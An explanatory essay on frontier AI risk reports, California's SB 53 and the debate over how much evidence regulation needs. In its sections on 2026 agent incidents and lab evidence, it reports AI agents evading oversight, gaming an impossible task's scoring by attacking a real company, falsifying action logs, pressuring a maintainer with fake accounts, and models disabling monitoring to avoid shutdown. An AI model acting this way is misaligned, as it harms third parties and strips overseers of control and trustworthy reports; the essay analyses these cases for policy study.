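# Policy recommendations for frontier AI developers and governments, and how expert risk reports shape regulation

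## What expert reports on frontier AI are, and who writes them

Expert reports on frontier AI give policymakers a specialist assessment of the dangers of the most capable AI models. Some only present evidence, while others also propose rules for the companies that build the models or new powers for governments. Their authors include university scientists, consultants, members of parliament, think tanks and the AI companies themselves. The best-known series dates to November 2023, when governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared assessment of the science.

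*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement over what the risks of frontier AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A reader of an expert report on these risks therefore needs to know what its key terms mean, who commissioned it, and whether a given sentence states a fact, gives advice or describes the law.

### Frontier models, developers and expert risk reports

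A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write, program, translate and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI software did one job. The set of frontier models changes as the technology improves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and none of the eight is near the frontier in December 2026.

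A court would struggle to apply a phrase like "most capable of its time", so laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, measured in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training on the same model. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A model below the threshold can still fit the verbal definition. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1 took only a few per cent of 10^26 operations, yet Bommasani and colleagues counted it as a frontier model.

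The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from a firm that builds a product on it or a hospital that uses the product. Usage of this term also varies. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer in its glossary as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" must have trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold, and the heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Advice that "developers should test their models" therefore applies to thousands of organisations under the report's definition but only a handful under SB 53's.

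In an expert risk report, people with recognised expertise assess AI risks for policymakers and may also make recommendations. Parliamentary committee reports fit this definition only loosely, since most MPs have no technical training in AI. They are included here because the committees question people who have that training in public and then report their conclusions.

### Five kinds of report

Scientific assessments summarise evidence and deliberately recommend no policy. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit and which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The published list includes China but not the United States. Panel members could give only technical feedback,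 as could industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over the text. Governments therefore have less control over this report than over those of the UN climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. The British government helps with administration through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and supplies part of the secretariat.

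Governments do not have to respond to a scientific assessment. Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, sent a copy of the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January 2025, the day it came out, but neither of them had to do anything further with it.

A report that an executive commissions starts from a narrower request. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to advise the state on generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Newsom chose the authors and set the question, but the authors settled the wording after outside experts had reviewed a draft. Bommasani and colleagues understood Newsom to want a focus on frontier models, so they left out jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. Nobody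 had to reply to them either, although within three months staff of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a bill that sought to implement their recommendations.

The US State Department commissioned a similar report from Gladstone AI, a small American company, which published it in March 2024 with a notice that its views were not the government's. Paying for a report does not mean that a government has adopted it, but readers can easily get that impression from a headline about a "government report".

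The members of a House of Commons departmental committee choose their line of inquiry, gather written and oral evidence, and can hire outside specialists by the day, according to the UK Parliament's official guide, *Select Committees*. The most recent large report of this kind is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the eleven MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat). They began their AI safety hearings on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of four AI companies followed, then the AI Security Institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The House ordered the report to be printed on 10 November, four weeks after the first hearing, which is very fast even though the committee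 had already taken evidence on AI in April.

Only the committee's members can amend its draft. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, chairs usually try to get every member to endorse the text because a unanimous report is better at winning support across parties. Seeking unanimity probably softens the language, though readers of the final version can't tell how much.

Committee reports are also the only kind here that governments are expected to answer. The British government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, but there is no penalty for lateness and replies are often late. Ministers may also reject every recommendation. In May 2024, just before a general election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on AI governance and addressed it to the next government, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally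 change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The government's reply was published more than seven months later, on 10 January 2025, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). On the two-month timetable, the reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027.

Think tanks and academics can publish proposals without being invited to. An early and influential example is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a large group of co-authors published in July 2023. The authors, and sometimes their funders, choose the subject. Colleagues and peer reviewers may press for changes, but no politician has to sign the result, so the authors can make proposals that a cross-party committee would struggle to agree on. Nobody is obliged to respond to these papers, and many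 get no response.

AI companies also publish policy proposals. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that lawmakers could apply to the largest developers. A company controls the timing and wording of its proposal, and no government has to respond. Unlike a safety framework, which is a developer's plan for testing and handling its own models, a policy proposal recommends rules for the company's competitors too. The company may know more about the technology than any outside author, but it also has a larger financial stake in the rules.

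The different kinds of report share some contributors. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, were also in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Agreement between two of these reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between reports by unconnected groups.

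### Findings, recommendations and duties

Readers, and quite a few journalists, run together three sorts of statement. Here is one subject, serious incidents involving AI, in all three forms:

- As a finding: nobody has systematic data on how often AI causes serious harm.
- As a recommendation: governments should make developers report serious incidents.
- As a legal duty: a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

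Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. This is a factual claim that better data could overturn. A recommendation to make incident reporting mandatory would be in the spirit of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which lists the absence of such reporting among ten gaps in British arrangements. The recommendation follows from the finding only if the missing data is worth collecting, developers would not supply it voluntarily, and an authority could do something useful with it. A person can accept the finding and reject any of these premises.

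The duty to report incidents comes from SB 53. A legal duty is often much narrower than the recommendation behind it. The British committee points to recent cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Under the definitions AGORA reproduces, such an episode is a critical safety incident only if it meets at least one of three conditions: someone died or was injured; the harm reached the law's catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage; or the model deceived its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raised the risk of such a catastrophe.

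Wording is a poor guide to whether a statement is a factual claim, a recommendation or a legal requirement. Bommasani and colleagues write that adverse event reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI". This is phrased as a fact, but it works as advice because it appears in a list of policy principles that officials could consider when they write laws. California's legislators then put nearly the same sentence at the start of SB 53, among the things the legislature "finds and declares". A legislative finding of this sort explains why lawmakers acted, but it is not a research result and does not require anyone to do anything. The duty to report comes later in the act, in the section that sets the deadlines.

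Voluntary commitments fall between advice and law. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of those companies were free to rewrite their frameworks, but SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it, so the state can enforce a document that began as a voluntary promise, even if its text hasn't changed.

### Main reports and laws, 2023 to December 2026

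- July 2023: Anderljung and co-authors publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- August 2023: The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee publishes an interim report on AI governance.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commission the *International AI Safety Report*.
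- February 2024: A House of Lords committee reports on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This is the subject of SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).
- March 2024: Gladstone AI publishes its report for the US State Department.
- May 2024: The Commons science committee publishes its final report on AI governance.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force. Its duties for general-purpose models apply a year later.
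- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, and asks for an expert report.
- January 2025: The first full *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- June 2025: The Californian working group publishes its final report.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Anthropic its transparency proposal.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
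- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers.
- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts its own frontier AI law, SB 315.
- September 2026: British MPs and peers publish the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).
- November 2026: The Commons business committee publishes *Guardrails for growth*.

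## How the reports describe risk

Two expert reports can name the same danger but make different claims about it. "AI could help someone build a biological weapon" might mean that testers have seen a model do so, or only that nobody has ruled it out. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues explain how they chose their topics and what sort of evidence they have for each.

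### The International AI Safety Report 2026

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at Bletchley Park. Just over 30 of them wrote the text, and the others advised or commented. The report lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, so the common description of a panel "from over 30 countries" is slightly inaccurate. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, a group of senior advisers and other reviewers commented on a consolidated version.

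The senior advisers disagree sharply. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. These disagreements are probably why the report so often presents the views of "some experts" and then those of "others". According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio.

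The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The writers narrowed the scope because they thought a careful summary would be most useful where the science is least developed, and because a new UN scientific panel was to cover the broader effects. That panel's preliminary report is dated 1 July 2026 (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). The omission of bias from the 2026 edition doesn't imply that it has become less of a problem.

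Bengio and colleagues sort the remaining risks by how the harm comes about:

- Malicious use, in which somebody sets out to do harm: scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, in which the system itself goes wrong: unreliable output and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which come from very wide use: effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

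The risk categories overlap. The international report discusses a model escaping human control under malfunctions, even when someone deliberately directs it to do so. "Systemic risk" also has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act, where it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model's help with a biological weapon could therefore be a systemic risk in EU law and a malicious-use risk in the international report.

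The quality of the evidence varies widely. The writers call it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities; in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. In one laboratory study, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. This shows that the behaviour is possible under pressure that researchers applied, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The modelling includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, which illustrate possible outcomes without predicting which will occur.

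The report discusses evidence gaps for every risk, and these passages are probably the most useful for a sceptical reader. For example, testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons could break national laws or treaties, so researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks and have to guess how far the results carry over. The report also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so the systems it calls "current" are about a year out of date. It describes agents that can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, but newer models can do much longer ones.

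### Three wordings of two risks

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the Gladstone plan for the US State Department, presents a "blueprint" for government intervention rather than a scientific assessment. SB 53 has a third purpose, since a legal definition has to specify which risks count for companies. The three documents describe loss of control and help with biological weapons as follows.

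| | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that new models could assist novices | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Harris and colleagues | Progress in AI is creating "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risks (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction) | The abilities of a future system could grow until nobody can "contain its impact" |
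| SB 53, in AGORA's text | A model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon | A model evades the control of its developer or user |

The first biological entry describes what companies could not rule out in their tests. It does not show that the models can help, much less that an attack is likely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Harris and colleagues sound much surer. They write of risks that are already "urgent and growing", although near the end of the same executive summary they call the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain".

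SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" and gives no percentage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's RAISE Act, as it then stood, was narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a company's staff put the chance of a mass-casualty attack with its model at one in 200, the risk would be foreseeable and arguably material, but hardly anyone would call the attack probable.

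The documents also differ on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Harris and colleagues use the term for harm "up to and including" human extinction. SB 53's threshold is far lower, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under these definitions, an attack with 51 victims and human extinction are both catastrophes, though extinction is more than 100 million times larger. The figure of 50 was a political choice. The bill's threshold was more than 100 people in July 2025, according to California State Assembly staff, and the legislature halved it within about two months.

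The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so if a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate homes, the deaths would probably fall outside it. The incident must also involve one of the types of conduct that the law lists, and some summaries are unclear about this. The Future of Privacy Forum presents evading control as an alternative to the 50 casualties, but the statute requires both a risk of harm on that scale and that the harm arise from an incident in which the model does something on the list. A model that briefly evaded its developer's control, with no prospect of serious harm, would not qualify. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information. A biological case might therefore depend on how much a model's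 tailored advice had added to what was already in textbooks.

Bengio and colleagues cite studies on both sides and list what evidence is missing. Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months, which is serious work but hard for an outsider to check. Their opening claim about weapons of mass destruction rests on four references: an earlier report of their own, a theoretical paper from 2019, a social media post about malware by Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. SB 53 only defines a type of risk, without claiming that it exists, so its definition needs no evidence.

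### The dispute over probabilities

None of these passages estimates the probability of catastrophe, but many people in the field do. They call this estimate p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use the term to mean literal extinction and others include lesser disasters, so two people who both say 10% may mean different things.

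Surveys at least put the question in fixed wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and randomly assigned them to one of three versions of a question about the likelihood of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version covered the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

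The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a much newer survey, from May and June 2026, about a much smaller event. Respondents estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median AI expert put this at 62%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, put it at 70%.

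The two surveys don't conflict, because a person can expect an accident with 50 deaths within 25 years and still think extinction very unlikely. The headline "experts put AI catastrophe at 62%" would be roughly fair under SB 53's definition, but badly misleading to anyone who took catastrophe to mean extinction. It would be only roughly fair because the survey's damage threshold is 100 times the law's, and the survey left out serious injuries, which the law counts.

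Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the case against extinction probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a trustworthy probability usually comes from a record of similar events, as with car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as with an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has neither, so forecasters can only offer personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at predicting an event that would happen at most once. Putting a percentage on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments choose policies that do some good across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

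A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that giving numbers makes people accountable, because anyone can later look up who predicted AI progress well. This is true for questions that resolve in a few years, but less so for extinction, unless skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Nobody knows whether it does.

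Aryeh Englander made what seems a stronger objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Englander asked how they can be confident of that if the risk is as hard to estimate as they believe, but added that the case for restrictions does not follow from this difficulty either.

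Officials have to decide in the meantime, and leaving a company alone is also a decision. A reader of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, who was writing a doctorate on risk assessment, suggested starting from the decision and asking what probability would change it. A minister who would require safety tests at any extinction risk above 1% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 10%. But if the minister would halt training only above 8%, the difference determines the decision, and the estimates are far too unreliable to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about extinction, but their argument is weaker for questions like the one about 50 deaths, which forecasters can score and which is closer to what the laws cover.

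### Evidence from a biology laboratory

A large trial published in the same month as the 2026 international report tested the claim that AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. All the participants received safety training but no laboratory teaching, and attempted a harmless stand-in for producing a virus.

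Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a gap that small. The result seems at odds with a test that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Answering questions about laboratory work is evidently much easier than helping a beginner do it. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

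The models may still have helped. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as many). The models in the trial are also well behind today's, and a study of novices can't settle whether AI mostly helps people who already have training.

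Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, and that larger studies should check this. Hong and colleagues ran a larger study and found a smaller effect. For beginners doing hands-on work with mid-2025 models, "substantially" now looks too strong, but "could not exclude" still holds. The trial lends little support to the "WMD-enabling" risks that the Gladstone plan described in early 2024. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" describes what the model supplies, so a model could meet that part of the definition by giving an excellent answer that the user fails to carry out.

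### Evidence from AI agents in 2026

The evidence on loss of control moved in the other direction. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for it. Models that misbehaved in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They wrote that systems could not yet sustain autonomous operation or combine several of the relevant abilities over long periods in the real world.

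In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Many had been given an accidentally impossible task and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small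 falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

These numbers are approximate. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators had far too much material to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

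In the attack, agents evaded oversight, divided up work among hundreds of copies and kept attacking a real company for several days. The February judgement that such combinations of abilities were beyond current systems needs revising. The attack was still not a loss of control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because activity on the message board fell away within days and regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as METR's account goes, extremely costly. That account also describes nothing near 50 casualties.

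The British government's own testers had a smaller incident in the same month. On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test run with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026). Nine of the ten were apparently runs of Claude Mythos 5, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among that model's 43. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

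The alarming rate of nine in 43 comes from one hacking test with the safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, from evaluations, training and other internal work, and found only four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, so the low count is only partly reassuring. Legislators can't infer from either number how often a model in ordinary use will do something similar.

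In their October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July attack in simulation to find out why it had happened. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

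Bengio and colleagues had worried that models might recognise a test and behave well until it ended, so that dangerous behaviour went unseen until release. In this case, a model mistook real people for part of a test and behaved badly. In a simulated replay, Anthropic found that the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions, but much less often than Mythos 5 and only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because in July the same reasoning preceded an attack on a real project.

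## How much evidence regulation needs

Legislators often have to decide about a risk before anyone has measured it well. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They write that acting too early can mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", but that "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable" to serious harm. The 2025 edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, said that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary and that waiting could even make mitigation impossible. The newer edition warns more strongly against early action, because it adds that an ineffective rule may be hard to remove, and slightly less strongly against delay.

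The dilemma persists for two reasons. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft and pass. Developers also keep much of the relevant information private, including their internal test results.

### The case for waiting

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing rules for computer systems only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of older technology. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI, published the essay three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Casado admits to an investor's bias and would like academics to inform policymakers instead. "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," Casado said at an event that Fortune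 (2024) covered.

Casado does not want AI to be lawless, since existing law already covers every new computer system. The argument against adding to that law needs three premises:

1. The severe harms are speculative.
2. Early rules are costly and hard to reverse.
3. Good evidence will arrive in time for governments to act on it.

Casado argues that the harms are speculative and the rules are costly. The argument also depends on an assumption Casado never states, that evidence will arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe.

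### Whether the harms are speculative

Casado points to two false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models were then used for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had seen no meaningful example of this.

Both points are fair criticisms of those predictions, but they have little bearing on later models. The remark about the threat landscape is also out of date. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that criminal groups and state-associated attackers used general-purpose AI in their operations.

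A clean safety record can also mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. Those successes helped people to neglect safety warnings. The example is a good reply to anyone who treats the absence of a disaster as proof of safety, but it is a weaker argument for acting without evidence, because the warnings were themselves evidence.

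How much evidence regulation needs also depends on what counts as marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether a model adds to the level of risk that society is used to from, say, search engines. Casado's definition is stricter and requires a new class of risk that calls for a "paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI made an ordinary bank scam ten times cheaper to run, the marginal risk would be large under Bommasani and colleagues' definition, but Casado's might not cover it.

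### Whether early rules are costly and hard to reverse

In notes to a podcast with Casado, a16z argues that rules on how companies develop AI are hard to define, easy to get round and likely to go out of date. According to the firm, uncertainty about regulation already discourages open-source releases, favours large companies over start-ups and pushes young researchers towards Chinese models. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for the worry that rules will go out of date, saying that laws that identify risky models by training compute may work less well now that developers can improve results by using more computing power on each answer.

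Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify delaying substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

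They propose fifteen process measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their frontier models, describe each model's intended use, assess its risks themselves and have outsiders do the same, and explain how they plan to reduce those risks. They would also monitor models after release, report serious incidents, and document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. Authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. The remaining measures would label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies.

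Wrongly applying a registration rule to a company creates some extra paperwork, a risk that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible". This seems right for registration but not for everything on their list. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on it. That is reassuring about those three, but a16z is concerned about smaller companies. The power to compare documents in court could also make the most cautious developer's practices the standard for everyone, which would in effect be a substantive rule.

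Another objection is that disclosure will lead to tougher regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society hardly needs protection from information about what it consumes. This reply is strong, though it assumes that legislators will interpret the information sensibly.

Inaction can be hard to reverse too. Casado cites internet worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, as a new risk that justified new policy. Bommasani and colleagues use the same history to show that policy came too late. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became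 much harder to fix as the network grew.

### Whether evidence will arrive in time

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. They also quote legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the documents in court. If nobody requires companies to keep these records, some of the evidence governments are waiting for will never exist.

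Research is slow even when everyone cooperates. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues is close to an ideal test of marginal risk because its control group could use the internet. But the results came out about half a year after the laboratory work, and developers had released newer models by then.

The historical argument is more contentious. Casper and colleagues write that industries called for more research to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They print unlabelled statements from a 1965 congressional hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047, and invite readers to guess the source of each. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

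A person with good reasons to want more research would use the same words as one who was stalling, so the similarity between the statements doesn't show that the speakers were stalling. The people raising the alarm turned out to be right in all four historical debates, but a fair sample would include false alarms such as GPT-2. Green's "always" is also too strong, because medicine regulators demand proof from the seller, so waiting for evidence delays the product.

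### What counts as evidence

Bommasani also led a 2024 proposal by seventeen researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which calls for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague". The California report, published a year later, is more concrete about what counts as evidence and how to get more of it.

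Bommasani and colleagues count any systematic analysis as evidence, because they think the science of testing AI is too immature for the standard of randomised trials often used in medicine. Their definition includes historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They note that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

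That example is an easy case because the physics of nuclear weapons is well understood. The AI evidence in the report is much less conclusive. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues say that such results probably don't demonstrate an immediate risk. The results are a good reason to look more closely at what developers find in their own tests, but they are too weak to be a good basis for banning a model.

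The California report recommends evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce information for later decisions: public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms. These measures are close in practice to what Casper and colleagues want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it goes beyond them.

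Neither group fully solves the problem of delay. A legislature that collects reports for three years before drafting a law may still act too late. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given capability level. A legislature could similarly pass a disclosure rule now and specify which findings would trigger stronger powers, though it would have to agree on the trigger before seeing the evidence.

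### The tobacco comparison

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as their main cautionary example of companies hiding evidence. In the 1950s, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the American Cancer Society found in 1954 that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. That year, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964.

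The first federal rule followed in 1966 and required one line on each cigarette packet saying that smoking may be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for this wording instead of stronger warnings, and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The federal rule then overrode tougher efforts by the states. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies had known, and in 1998 the four largest agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

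The comparison with tobacco holds where a company knows more about its product than the public does and profits from selling it. It also shows that a process rule can do harm by blocking better ones, as the 1966 cigarette warning did. Casper and colleagues don't address this weakness in the case for process rules.

The comparison with tobacco fails because the evidence is different. Researchers could count smokers' deaths without the manufacturers' help, so the case against cigarettes was strong long before anyone outside the companies saw their files. Opening those files in 1954 would still have helped to settle the question. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so there are no deaths to count, and developers may not know whether their models could help cause one. Their files might contain only a lot of inconclusive tests.

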